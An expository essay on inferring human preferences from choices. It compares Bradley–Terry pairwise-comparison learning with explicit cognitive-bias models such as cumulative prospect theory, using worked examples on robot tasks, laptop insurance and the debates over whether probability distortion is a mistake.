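# Modelling Cognitive Biases Explicitly or Learning Preferences from Pairwise Comparisons

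## How choices are turned into preferences

Preference inference means using people's choices to estimate what they want. Economists use it to forecast how people will respond to a new tax, and engineers use it to set objectives for robots and language models. Every method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. This assumption is hard to get right because people have biases, such as giving small risks too much weight or caring too much about getting a reward today. Researchers mainly handle this either by including a particular bias in the assumption when they infer preferences, or by collecting many choices between two options, fitting preferences to them, and treating whatever does not fit as noise.

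A person might turn down a short route with a 1% risk of a collision because they hate collisions so much that the risk outweighs the minutes saved. Or they might mind collisions about as much as anyone else does, but treat 1% as a much larger probability. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) argues that any particular behaviour could be explained either by what the person wants or by a bias in how they plan. The two explanations predict different choices when the risk changes. Someone who hates collisions will refuse a 30% risk almost regardless of how much time the route saves, while someone who only exaggerates small probabilities may judge 30% roughly accurately and accept it if the route saves enough time.

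A *reward function* gives every outcome a number for how much the person wants it, which economists call utility. A *choice model* gives the probability that a person with a given reward function will pick each option. To infer preferences, the analyst looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely under the choice model. The same choices can therefore yield a different reward function if the analyst uses a different choice model.

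The usual standard for choices under risk is *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its actual probability. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average. If a point is a unit of utility, the unstable tower has slightly higher expected utility. Ten people did the task in the laboratory and were encouraged to score as many points as they could, but they built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

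A *bias model* is a choice model that includes a named, systematic departure from maximising expected utility. The usual candidate for towers and collisions is cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a descriptive theory of choice under risk in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The most common choice model for two options goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

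P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward function, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably choices follow rewards. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the reward difference is 1. With β = 1, the person picks A with probability σ(1), or about 73% of the time. With β = 3, this rises to about 95%. With β = 0, it is 50% whatever the rewards are, so a comparison carries no information about the reward difference, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out.

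Fitting the model means working backwards from choices to rewards. If a person picks A 73 times in 100, the estimate of β(r(A) − r(B)) is the log-odds, ln(73/27), or about 1. The comparisons determine only this product. Doubling both rewards, from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, and halving β, from 1 to 0.5, leaves the product at 1 and the probability at 73%. So comparisons alone, however many there are, cannot distinguish a steady person with a mild preference from an erratic person with a strong one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating β takes a calibration task in which the analyst already knows the rewards. The common form of the model sets β to 1. Adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the probability unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain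 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

This does little harm when the aim is to find out which option a person likes best, because stretching and shifting don't change the ranking. It matters more when comparing how strongly two people feel. In both cases the ambiguity is milder than the one about the collision, where the rival explanations have different implications for what the person would accept at another level of risk.

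Two different explanations of the randomness in people's choices lead to the same formula. Economists use "random utility", which Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person adds a private shock, such as a passing mood, to each option's reward and then always takes the option with the highest total. The analyst cannot see the shocks, so the choices look random. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used for extreme values, the choices have the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead assume that the person settles for options that are on average within some margin of the best. The wider the margin, the lower β. Because private shocks can produce the same choices, a low β need not mean that the person is irrational, despite the parameter's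 name.

### Random error and systematic bias

In both stories the errors are random and independent from one choice to the next, and the option with the higher reward is still chosen at least half the time. A systematic bias shifts choices in the same direction each time, and the formula cannot always reproduce this. In the tower example, with points as rewards, it cannot give the stable tower more than a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever β is, because 20 is less than 21. Kwon and colleagues say that noisily rational models in general have this limit. If a person usually picks the worse option, the closest such a model can come is to predict that they pick it half the time. To account for the 75%, the analyst has to change something other than β, such as the reward function (extra points may be worth less and less to the person) or the choice model (the person may give a sure thing extra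 weight).

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the analyst already knows that the person wants the shortest walk, the standard model still predicts route B for day five with high confidence, because it treats each day's lapse as unrelated to the last. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and that better policies are more likely. Four days on route A are then evidence about the policy, so their model predicts route A. It does not need to specify the bias, which could be habit or muscle memory.

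More data reduces random error but not a shared bias. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong interest in social justice, and asked people which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show what goes wrong when one fixed β represents all human error. Asking another thousand people would mostly produce the same answer, and a model that treats errors as noise would become more confident in it.

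### Comparisons are data, bias models are assumptions

To infer preferences from choices, an analyst needs some data and some assumption about how the person came to choose. A *pairwise comparison*, which records that a person preferred one of two options, is a form of data, and a bias model is such an assumption. The analyst can pick the two separately, so they are not rival methods, although people often talk as if they were.

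Jeon and colleagues show how far the separation goes. They treat comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, and put them all through one formula, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward). Someone who demonstrates a path has implicitly chosen it over every other path they could have taken. Someone who hits the off switch could have left the robot alone, and preferred a robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. With exactly two options the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Swapping in a bias model is a separate decision, which gives four combinations:

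| | Without a bias model | With a bias model |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairwise comparisons** | People pick the better of two chatbot answers | Simulated users compare risky robot manoeuvres, and the learner allows for distorted probabilities |
| **Other behaviour** | Travellers' routes in map data | Simulated driving, and the learner allows for short-sightedness |

Developers mostly train language models on comparisons without a bias model. In an example Liu and colleagues give from a public dataset, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The user preferred the longer answer. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, on large numbers of such judgements.

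*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparisons, but changes the assumption about how people value the options. Its simulated users compare manoeuvres for a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. The probability of preferring A is still σ(β(V(A) − V(B))), where V is the value of a manoeuvre. A learner without a bias model computes V as expected utility, while a learner with one uses cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Horter and colleagues also work with comparisons, but correct for bias by lowering β wherever a judgement looks biased.

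Rewards can also be inferred from behaviour other than comparisons, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. An earlier model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample. Both models assume that people choose good routes, with some random error.

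In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) add biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion to simulated behaviour. In one example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right. An analyst can therefore infer the preference from the short-sighted driver's behaviour, provided that the analyst has modelled the bias.

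*Comparison learning*, which means fitting a reward function to pairwise comparisons without modelling any particular bias, still assumes a model of how people choose. This is nearly always Bradley–Terry, which can be wrong. Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of about 1, and under the model these add up to 2, which means the person must pick A over C 88% of the time. Someone who does so only 60% of the time does not fit the model at any β. The usual version also gives every person and every question the same β. Some variants loosen this a little, such as one described by Kaufmann and colleagues in which people answer completely at random in 10% of cases, but they still treat error as random.

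A bias can also fit the formula well. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people who judge chatbot answers tend to favour assertive ones over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without help. If they do so consistently, the reward model learns to give assertive answers higher scores, and the error doesn't show up as a poor fit. The amount of harm depends on the bias. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

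### What to settle before fitting anything

Whether to keep a bias in the result depends on what the result is for. Kwon and colleagues wanted a robot arm to anticipate which cup a person would reach for, so its predictions had to include the person's caution. People finished their towers faster with a robot that allowed for it. Horter and colleagues want the preference a person would express without the bias, so they need to remove its effect. Economists often also want to judge who would gain from a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred Danish consumers' preferences over cars and used them to work out the effects of a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol.

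The next step is to name the suspected bias specifically enough to write it as a formula, such as "people treat small probabilities as larger than they are" rather than "people are irrational." The formula need not be exact. Chan and colleagues found evidence that modelling the right type of bias, with its strength only roughly right, still worked better than assuming noisy rationality. But a bias model can do worse when the bias is absent. When the simulated users of Tung and colleagues followed expected utility, the learner that assumed expected utility did best, because the extra CPT parameters added unneeded flexibility. An analyst who cannot name a plausible bias has a decent reason to use comparison learning.

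Which data an analyst needs depends on the suspected bias. Tung and colleagues observe that standard questions in robotics show people two finished paths with certain outcomes. Such questions cannot reveal how anyone weighs a probability, so studying the refused route requires choices in which the risk varies. Demonstrations also require the analyst to guess what else the person might have done, whereas both options in a comparison are known. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. Their experiments favoured using demonstrations while little is known about the reward and comparisons later for fine-tuning.

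The last step is to check the result, which is hard because nobody can observe a person's true reward function. Chan and colleagues explain that asking people to state it does not help much, since biases may affect the statement too. Researchers therefore tend to simulate a person with a known reward function and a known bias, generate choices, and see what the method recovers. Tung and colleagues score their learners by *action regret*, the value lost when the learned model rather than the true model picks the action. The CPT learner did much better on simulated users with CPT biases, which is good evidence that the method works if people are like the simulation. Finding out whether they are requires experiments with real people, which Tung and colleagues have yet to run. An analyst can test predictions on new choices by real people, but this cannot distinguish between two explanations of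 the refused route that make the same predictions.

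## Deciding whether to keep the bias or remove it

Suppose a $1,000 laptop has a 1% chance of breaking beyond repair this year, and its owner pays $15 to insure it. Without insurance, the owner would lose $10 on average. Ordinary caution about money does not explain paying $15, because someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility of wealth would pay at most about $10.10. But if the owner treats 1% as though it were 2%, the policy looks worth about $20. Whether a model of the owner should also double the probability depends on what the model is for.

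### One insurance policy, three purposes

An insurer that wants to forecast sales should keep the bias. A model that assumes expected utility will wrongly predict that few people buy at $15. The insurer doesn't need to know whether its customers are confused or careful, as long as they keep behaving the same way. Their reason for buying matters if the insurer rewrites its leaflet, because a clearer explanation might deter a confused customer but not a careful one.

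An adviser who chooses on the owner's behalf wants to know what the owner would choose on reflection. If the doubling is a slip, the adviser needs the bias model to interpret the purchase but should drop it when making the decision. An adviser without a bias model would conclude that losing the laptop is as bad for this person as losing at least $1,500, since 1% of $1,500 is $15, and would go on to insure them too heavily. An adviser with the bias model can explain the purchase by a loss of $1,000, apply the actual 1%, and turn the policy down. (If the owner would also lose a week's work, the loss really might be $1,500, and then the policy is worth buying.)

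A company training a chatbot may want answers that people approve of. Suppose raters compare two replies to the laptop owner, one that recommends the policy and one that explains that it costs more than the average loss. If most raters also overweight small risks, they may prefer the first reply, and a reward model that predicts their approval should score it higher. The adviser would consider that score a failure. The relevant bias is now that of the raters, who don't own the laptop or pay the $15 and may be responding to a confident tone as much as to the risk. If the company wants to serve the owner, approval data alone is the wrong data for that purpose.

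### The case for expected utility

Advising the owner requires deciding whether they are right to insure, but forecasting sales and winning approval do not. The orthodox view is that overweighting a small risk is a mistake. One argument for this view is that insuring loses money in the long run, since someone who buys 100 such policies spends $1,500 to avoid about $1,000 of losses. This is persuasive for laptops, but less so for a risk that a person faces once and could not recover from.

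The other argument is about consistency, and the usual test is a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Risk and Rationality* presents it with four gambles over the same three events:

| Chance of the event | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **89%** | OK | OK | Bad | Bad |
| **10%** | OK | Good | OK | Good |
| **1%** | OK | Bad | OK | Bad |

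Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, and L4 to L3, because both are long shots and L4 has the better prize. No utilities make both preferences fit expected utility, because L1's expected utility minus L2's is 0.11u(OK) − 0.10u(Good) − 0.01u(Bad), and L3's minus L4's is the same. L1 and L2 differ only in the last two rows, as do L3 and L4. In those rows, L1 has the same prizes as L3, and L2 has the same prizes as L4. Defenders of expected utility therefore say that the 89% row gives no reason to choose differently in the two cases.

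### Buchak's defence of giving weight to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it can. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), she objects that expected utility does not let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its worst possible outcome. A person who prefers L1 may like that it rules out Bad altogether, which is a feature of the whole gamble and not of any one event.

Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the utility of the worst, which the person gets at a minimum, and adds each increase in utility multiplied by r(P), where P is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², improvements that might not happen count for less. With r(P) = P² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Bad, OK and Good,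 L1 scores 1 against 0.9901 for L2, and L4 scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for L3, so both popular preferences are consistent.

For the laptop, with utility measured in dollars, going without insurance scores −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000, or −$19.90, so the owner should pay the $15. Treating 1% as 2% gave almost the same figure, but on Buchak's account the owner has the probability right and cares more about the bad case. If Buchak is right, an adviser who "corrects" the purchase removes something the owner wants.

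Her argument does not apply to every form of probability distortion. With r(P) = P², a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 is worth only 10 cents. Someone who buys insurance and also pays $20 for that ticket fits the pattern that prospect theory predicts, and concern about the worst case can't explain buying the ticket. A differently shaped r could fit both purchases, but it would need a different justification. So it is worth finding out how the owner treats unlikely gains before deciding that the insurance reflects a considered attitude.

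Pettigrew (2020) defends expected utility theory in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* by arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. A common way to do this is to redescribe the outcomes, so that losing a laptop after refusing insurance counts as worse than just losing a laptop. The redescription makes buying the insurance consistent with expected utility theory, and therefore rational, so it gives the adviser no reason to refuse the policy.

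### Is there an undistorted preference to recover?

An analyst who removes a bias assumes that the person has an underlying preference without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call it *preference purification* when analysts treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They object that this approach implicitly treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell, a view they find psychologically and philosophically problematic. An analyst can calculate what the laptop owner would do with a weight of 1% instead of 2%, but that doesn't show that any part of the owner already has that preference.

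Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, answers that purification does not need the inner agent if rationality is structural, meaning that it concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. I may be irrational to hold two conflicting preferences even if no hidden reasoner has resolved the conflict. This seems a good answer to the psychological objection, but in practice consistency alone does not determine which preference to change. Someone with the Allais preferences could become consistent by switching to either L2 or L3.

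The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid reconstructing preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they count x as better than y for a person, roughly, if the person never chooses y when x is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends this approach because it requires no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. If the owner buys the policy however the seller describes it, buying counts as better. If they buy on hearing that 1% of laptops break but decline on hearing that 99% survive, the criterion doesn't rank the two options. Leaving them unranked is honest, but it doesn't much help an adviser who has to choose one. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, such as setting aside choices made under a misunderstanding, which again raises the question of what counts as a misunderstanding.

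### The same pattern without any risk

If people overweight small probabilities because of a special dislike of risk, the overweighting should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by showing people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held a loss of $25 and the rest held nothing. In the lottery version, the participant got the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant got the average of all 100 boxes, a certain loss of $2.50, so valuing it at any other amount was an error. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by repeatedly choosing between the boxes and a sure amount that changed in small steps.

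On average, the 184 people in the main online sample treated the certain loss of $2.50 as larger than it was, just as they did with the 10% chance of losing $25. The full "fourfold pattern" of prospect theory, in which people are cautious about unlikely losses and likely gains but take risks on likely losses and unlikely gains, was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the pattern more strongly in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that these distortions are largely mistakes made in response to complexity, and that welfare analysis should not accommodate them. For the laptop, this means removing the distortion from the advice but keeping it in the sales forecast.

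Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the result to a confusing design. Three-quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. If the right answer is $2.50 and most of the listed amounts are higher, someone answering at random will usually overvalue the boxes.

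Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that among the quarter of participants who made no errors, the mean valuation of the mirrors still departs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations remains. He also argues that the questions were meant to teach participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before going on. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as participants worked through them, and only 10% consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery.

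The two sides describe different parts of the same data. The median shows that the typical participant who got every question right could value a mirror correctly and still distorted the lottery, which is hard to explain by trouble with averages. The mean shows that when people in this group made errors, they mostly erred in one direction. But random answers lean in that direction too, so the mean alone can't distinguish a mental shortcut from inattention. Later experiments with simple two-way choices have not settled the dispute. Oprea cites one in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, and Data Colada describes another in which they treated them quite differently.

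In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran similar comparisons with more than 4,000 people, using gambles that could win money but not lose it. Participants chose the safe option in 76% of risky tasks and in 64% of riskless copies, where correct choices would have produced 50%. When participants first had to fill in what each ticket would pay, the excess caution became much weaker in the riskless tasks but not in the risky ones. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that risky and riskless choices looked similar mainly because people mistook riskless tasks for risky ones. They studied general caution and a relative of the Allais preferences, so their results don't directly settle how people weigh a rare loss, but they make me doubt that an error in a riskless copy is enough to show that the original choice was a mistake.

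If the critics are right, the evidence from mirrors gives an adviser no reason to remove the distortion. The evidence also doesn't show that the distortion is rational, because people can make mistakes about risk that they don't make about averages.

### Asking people how sure they are

Another way to look for mistakes is to ask people how sure they are of their answers. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, ran experiments with more than 3,000 people on lotteries, beliefs and economic forecasts. After participants valued a lottery, the researchers asked how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a $1 window around their answer. This measures doubt about the decision itself. For example, someone can know that a lottery gives them a 50% chance of $10 and still not know whether they would swap it for $4.

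In Enke and Graeber's experiments, people reported some doubt in more than 80% of lottery valuations. The more doubt they had, the less their valuations responded to the probabilities. When they had none, the median valuation showed essentially no probability weighting. Making some lotteries harder, by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or adding a second stage, increased both the doubt and the distortion. So an analyst who measures how much someone overweights a 1% chance in a complicated questionnaire may not be able to subtract the same amount from a simple insurance decision.

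Bernheim and colleagues tried treating doubtful choices as mistakes and discarding them. People chose the safe option 43% of the time when they reported confidence below 50 out of 100, compared with 78% otherwise. By this test, the mistake was being too bold, which is the opposite of the conclusion from the riskless copies. In a follow-up, when people doubted a risky choice, half the time their main reason was that they couldn't know what the option would pay. Bernheim and colleagues interpret this as doubt about the outcome, not about the decision.

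Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. In 74% of the cases where not knowing the payout was the top reason, people said it made it hard to tell which option they preferred. But Enke and Graeber agree that doubt does not reliably indicate a mistake, and they now suggest a middle ground. Someone unsure of their own preferences may sensibly move towards a middling answer, and a well-meaning planner with the same information would do no better. On this view, there may be no exact preference for an adviser to uncover, and a purchase made in doubt is best treated as weak evidence of what the owner wants. A learner could give such a choice less weight without assuming that it is wrong.

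### The charge of paternalism

The owner agreed to the $15 policy, so an adviser who cancels it puts a theory about how the owner thinks ahead of the owner's decision. Bernheim and colleagues observe that, under classical liberal principles, overruling a free choice requires a high standard of proof. On that view, calling a sound choice a mistake is worse than missing a real mistake. I don't think the evidence on probability weighting meets that standard for a blanket correction.

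A narrower correction is easier to defend. If the owner buys because an advertisement led them to believe that 5% of laptops break, the adviser can correct that belief without judging how much the owner should mind losing one. But checks for particular misunderstandings miss some mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where Bernheim and colleagues knew the right answers, their comprehension check missed about a quarter of the wrong choices.

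The adviser can also explain that the policy costs $15 and the average loss is $10, and let the owner decide. If the owner still wants the policy, that is better evidence of what they want on reflection than any calculation made on their behalf. But explaining takes time, and the wording can influence the decision. A system that makes thousands of small decisions without asking also can't use this approach.

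Keeping the bias is also paternalistic. A chatbot that has learned its raters' fear of rare losses will recommend the insurance policy to everyone who asks, including people who don't share that fear.

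## Encoding distorted probability with prospect theory

The insurer and the adviser need a formula for how the laptop owner treats a 1% risk. The usual choice is cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). CPT classifies each outcome as a gain or a loss, assigns it a value, and multiplies that value by a decision weight instead of a probability.

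### Gains, losses and the value function

Textbook expected utility depends on what a person ends up with. In CPT, value depends on the change from a *reference point*, which is often what the person has now. If x is the gain or loss, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar counts slightly less than the one before. The loss aversion parameter, λ, is 2.25. Winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 about −129, so most even bets look bad. Tversky and Kahneman's median participant would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $202.

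### The weighting function

The probability weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains. For losses, δ = 0.69 takes the place of γ. A value of 1 would make w(p) equal to p. Lower values produce an upside-down S, steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, which exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by treating impossibility and certainty as boundaries near which people are more sensitive to change. Raising the chance of a prize from 90% to 100% has more effect than raising it from 30% to 40%.

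A 5% chance of winning $100 gets a weight of w(0.05) = 0.161/1.222, or about 0.13. The numerator is 0.05^0.61. The denominator adds 0.95^0.61, which is 0.969, to the numerator and raises the sum, 1.130, to the power 1/0.61. Multiplying the weight by v(100) gives 7.6, which is the value of about $10 for certain, although the expected value of the gamble is only $5. For the laptop, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 gets a weight of 0.040, and the owner would pay up to about $26 for insurance.

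These parameters are medians of values fitted separately to the choices of 25 graduate students, and they don't reproduce even the median choices exactly. The parameters value the 5% chance of $100 at $10, while the median participant valued it at $14. For the coin toss, they imply a required gain of about $274, while the median participant required $202. The parameters are reasonable starting values, but an analyst with data on the people concerned should fit new ones.

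### Why the 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities

In the original 1979 version of prospect theory, w applied to each outcome's probability separately, which can overvalue gambles with many outcomes. For example, a ticket might pay $91, $92 and so on up to $100, each with a 10% chance. A sure $100 *dominates* this ticket, which never pays more and usually pays less. But w(0.1) is 0.186, so the ten weights add up to 1.86, and the ticket comes out as attractive as about $194 in cash. To avoid this, the 1979 version needed an extra assumption, such as that people discard obviously dominated options before evaluating the rest.

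The 1992 version instead applies w to the probability of doing *at least* this well, and gives each outcome the increase in w that it contributes. Buchak's r(P) in the previous section works in the same way. Here are the weights for a gamble with three prizes:

| Prize | Probability | Chance of at least this much | w of that chance | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$100** | 10% | 10% | 0.186 | 0.186 |
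| **$50** | 80% | 90% | 0.712 | 0.525 |
| **$10** | 10% | 100% | 1 | 0.288 |

The weights for a gamble with only gains add up to 1, so the value of the ten-prize ticket lies between v(91) and v(100), and the sure $100 is worth more. The three-prize gamble is worth the same as a certain payment of about $46.50, although its expected value is $51.

An outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. The top and bottom prizes both have a 10% chance, but the bottom one gets about one and a half times as much weight. If the $10 prize rises to $60, it becomes the middle prize and its weight changes to w(0.2) − w(0.1), or 0.074, although its probability hasn't changed. CPT therefore overweights unlikely outcomes at the extremes but not in the middle. A rare collision gets extra weight because it is the worst outcome, and a rare minor delay may get less weight than its probability.

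For losses, counting starts from the worst outcome, and w uses δ. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate a mixed gamble with a die game in which the player wins the number rolled, in dollars, if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The game's expected value is 50 cents. The gains of $6, $4 and $2 get weights of 0.239, 0.097 and 0.085, and the losses of $5, $3 and $1 get 0.231, 0.119 and 0.105. With loss aversion included, the total value is −1.44, so the player would pay about 60 cents to avoid the game.

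The six weights add up to only 0.87, because gains and losses have separate curves. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1, which departs from the 1992 theory. Rescaling can't make this game attractive, but it makes its value about 14% more negative, which can matter when comparing it with another gamble. Anyone who reuses published parameters should check whether the weights were rescaled.

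### Prelec's curve

A popular alternative comes from the economist Drazen Prelec. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derives it from assumptions about how people compare gambles:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Prelec's formula gives a curve with the same general shape as the 1992 curves, but it always crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever γ is. The 1992 curves cross at about 0.34 for gains and 0.38 for losses. The more important difference is at probabilities near zero. One chance in a million and two chances in a million feel much the same to most people. When the chance doubles from one in a million to two, Prelec's formula with γ = 0.65 increases the weight by only about 20%, while the 1992 formula for gains increases it by about 53%. Stott (2006) fitted 256 versions of CPT to experimental choices, and the best version used Prelec's curve with a power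 value function and a logit choice rule, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The parameter γ does not mean the same thing in both formulas, so an analyst can't take its value from one and put it in the other:

| Probability | 1992 formula, γ = 0.61 | Prelec, γ = 0.61 | Prelec, γ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| **1%** | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| **5%** | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.130 |
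| **50%** | 0.421 | 0.449 | 0.455 |

Prelec uses 0.65 to show that the curve is close to earlier estimates. With that value, the curve almost matches the 1992 formula at 5% but gives twice the weight at 0.1%. Choosing the right γ therefore doesn't settle how to weight very rare events. Tversky and Kahneman describe their formula as a good approximation between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may either greatly exaggerate very small probabilities or ignore them. Both columns are extrapolations for a robot with a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision.

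Tung and colleagues give one group of simulated users in their simulations of robots among pedestrians Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 values of γ and δ, but use Prelec's formula. A 1% chance of a loss then gets a weight of 0.057 instead of 0.040, so these users are more afraid of rare collisions than the 1992 estimates imply. This probably matters little for the comparison between learners.

### Putting CPT into the Bradley–Terry formula

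The choice formula itself stays the same, except that the CPT value of each option, V, replaces its reward:

V(A) = Σ πᵢ v(r(oᵢ) − r₀)

Here r(oᵢ) is the reward of outcome i, πᵢ is its decision weight, and r₀ is the reward at the reference point. Expected utility is a special case, because setting the exponent, λ, γ and δ to 1 turns V into expected utility minus r₀, and r₀ cancels when the formula subtracts one option's V from the other's. A change in the scale of the rewards can still be offset by a change in β. Doubling r₀ and every reward multiplies every V by 2^0.88, or about 1.84, and dividing β by the same factor restores the original choice probabilities.

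The tower task from the first section shows how much the model's predictions depend on r₀. In 75% of trials, people chose the stable tower, worth a sure 20 points, over the unstable one, which had a 20% chance of yielding 105. If the reference point is zero, the 1992 parameters give the stable tower a value of 14.0 and the unstable one 15.7, because the 20% chance gets a weight of 0.26. With β = 1, the model predicts that people choose the stable tower only 15% of the time, and no positive β can raise this above 50%.

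Now suppose that people treat the 20 points as already theirs. The stable tower then has a value of zero. The unstable one offers an unlikely gain of 85 and a likely loss of 20, so its value falls to −8.0, and a β of about 0.14 reproduces the 75%. The reward function and the other CPT parameters are the same in both calculations. So adding CPT to the formula is not enough to explain caution, and an analyst who leaves the reference point at zero may predict the opposite of what people do.

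An adviser who drops the probability weighting still has to decide what to do with the value function v. Someone may have good reason to care less about each extra point, and then the curvature of v describes what they want and should stay.

### Coherent risk measures

Robotics researchers also encode caution with *risk measures*, which turn an uncertain cost into a single number. A risk measure is *coherent* if it satisfies four conditions, which *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) explains with an imaginary agency that demands a deposit before anyone can operate a robot. If one robot never costs less than another, its deposit must be at least as large. Adding a guaranteed cost of $20 must add $20 to the deposit. Doubling every cost must double the deposit. The deposit for two robots together must not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do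 well when the other fails.

A common example is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of cases, with the size of that share chosen by the analyst. If the laptop owner looks at the worst half, the 1% chance of a breakdown makes up 2% of that half, and the average cost is $20. This is the same as treating the 1% chance as though it were 2%, as the owner did in the previous section.

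Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking a set of possible probabilities and calculating the expected cost under the worst of them. For this owner, the set includes every chance of a breakdown up to 2%. The idea also works when nobody knows the probabilities. In a puzzle named after Daniel Ellsberg, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour pays $10. If they allow for anything between 40% and 60% red in the second urn, either bet on it is worth $4 in the worst case, compared with $5 for the first urn. A weighting function alone can't explain this, because the second urn has no stated probability to put into it. (The full version of CPT can, by giving weights directly to events.)

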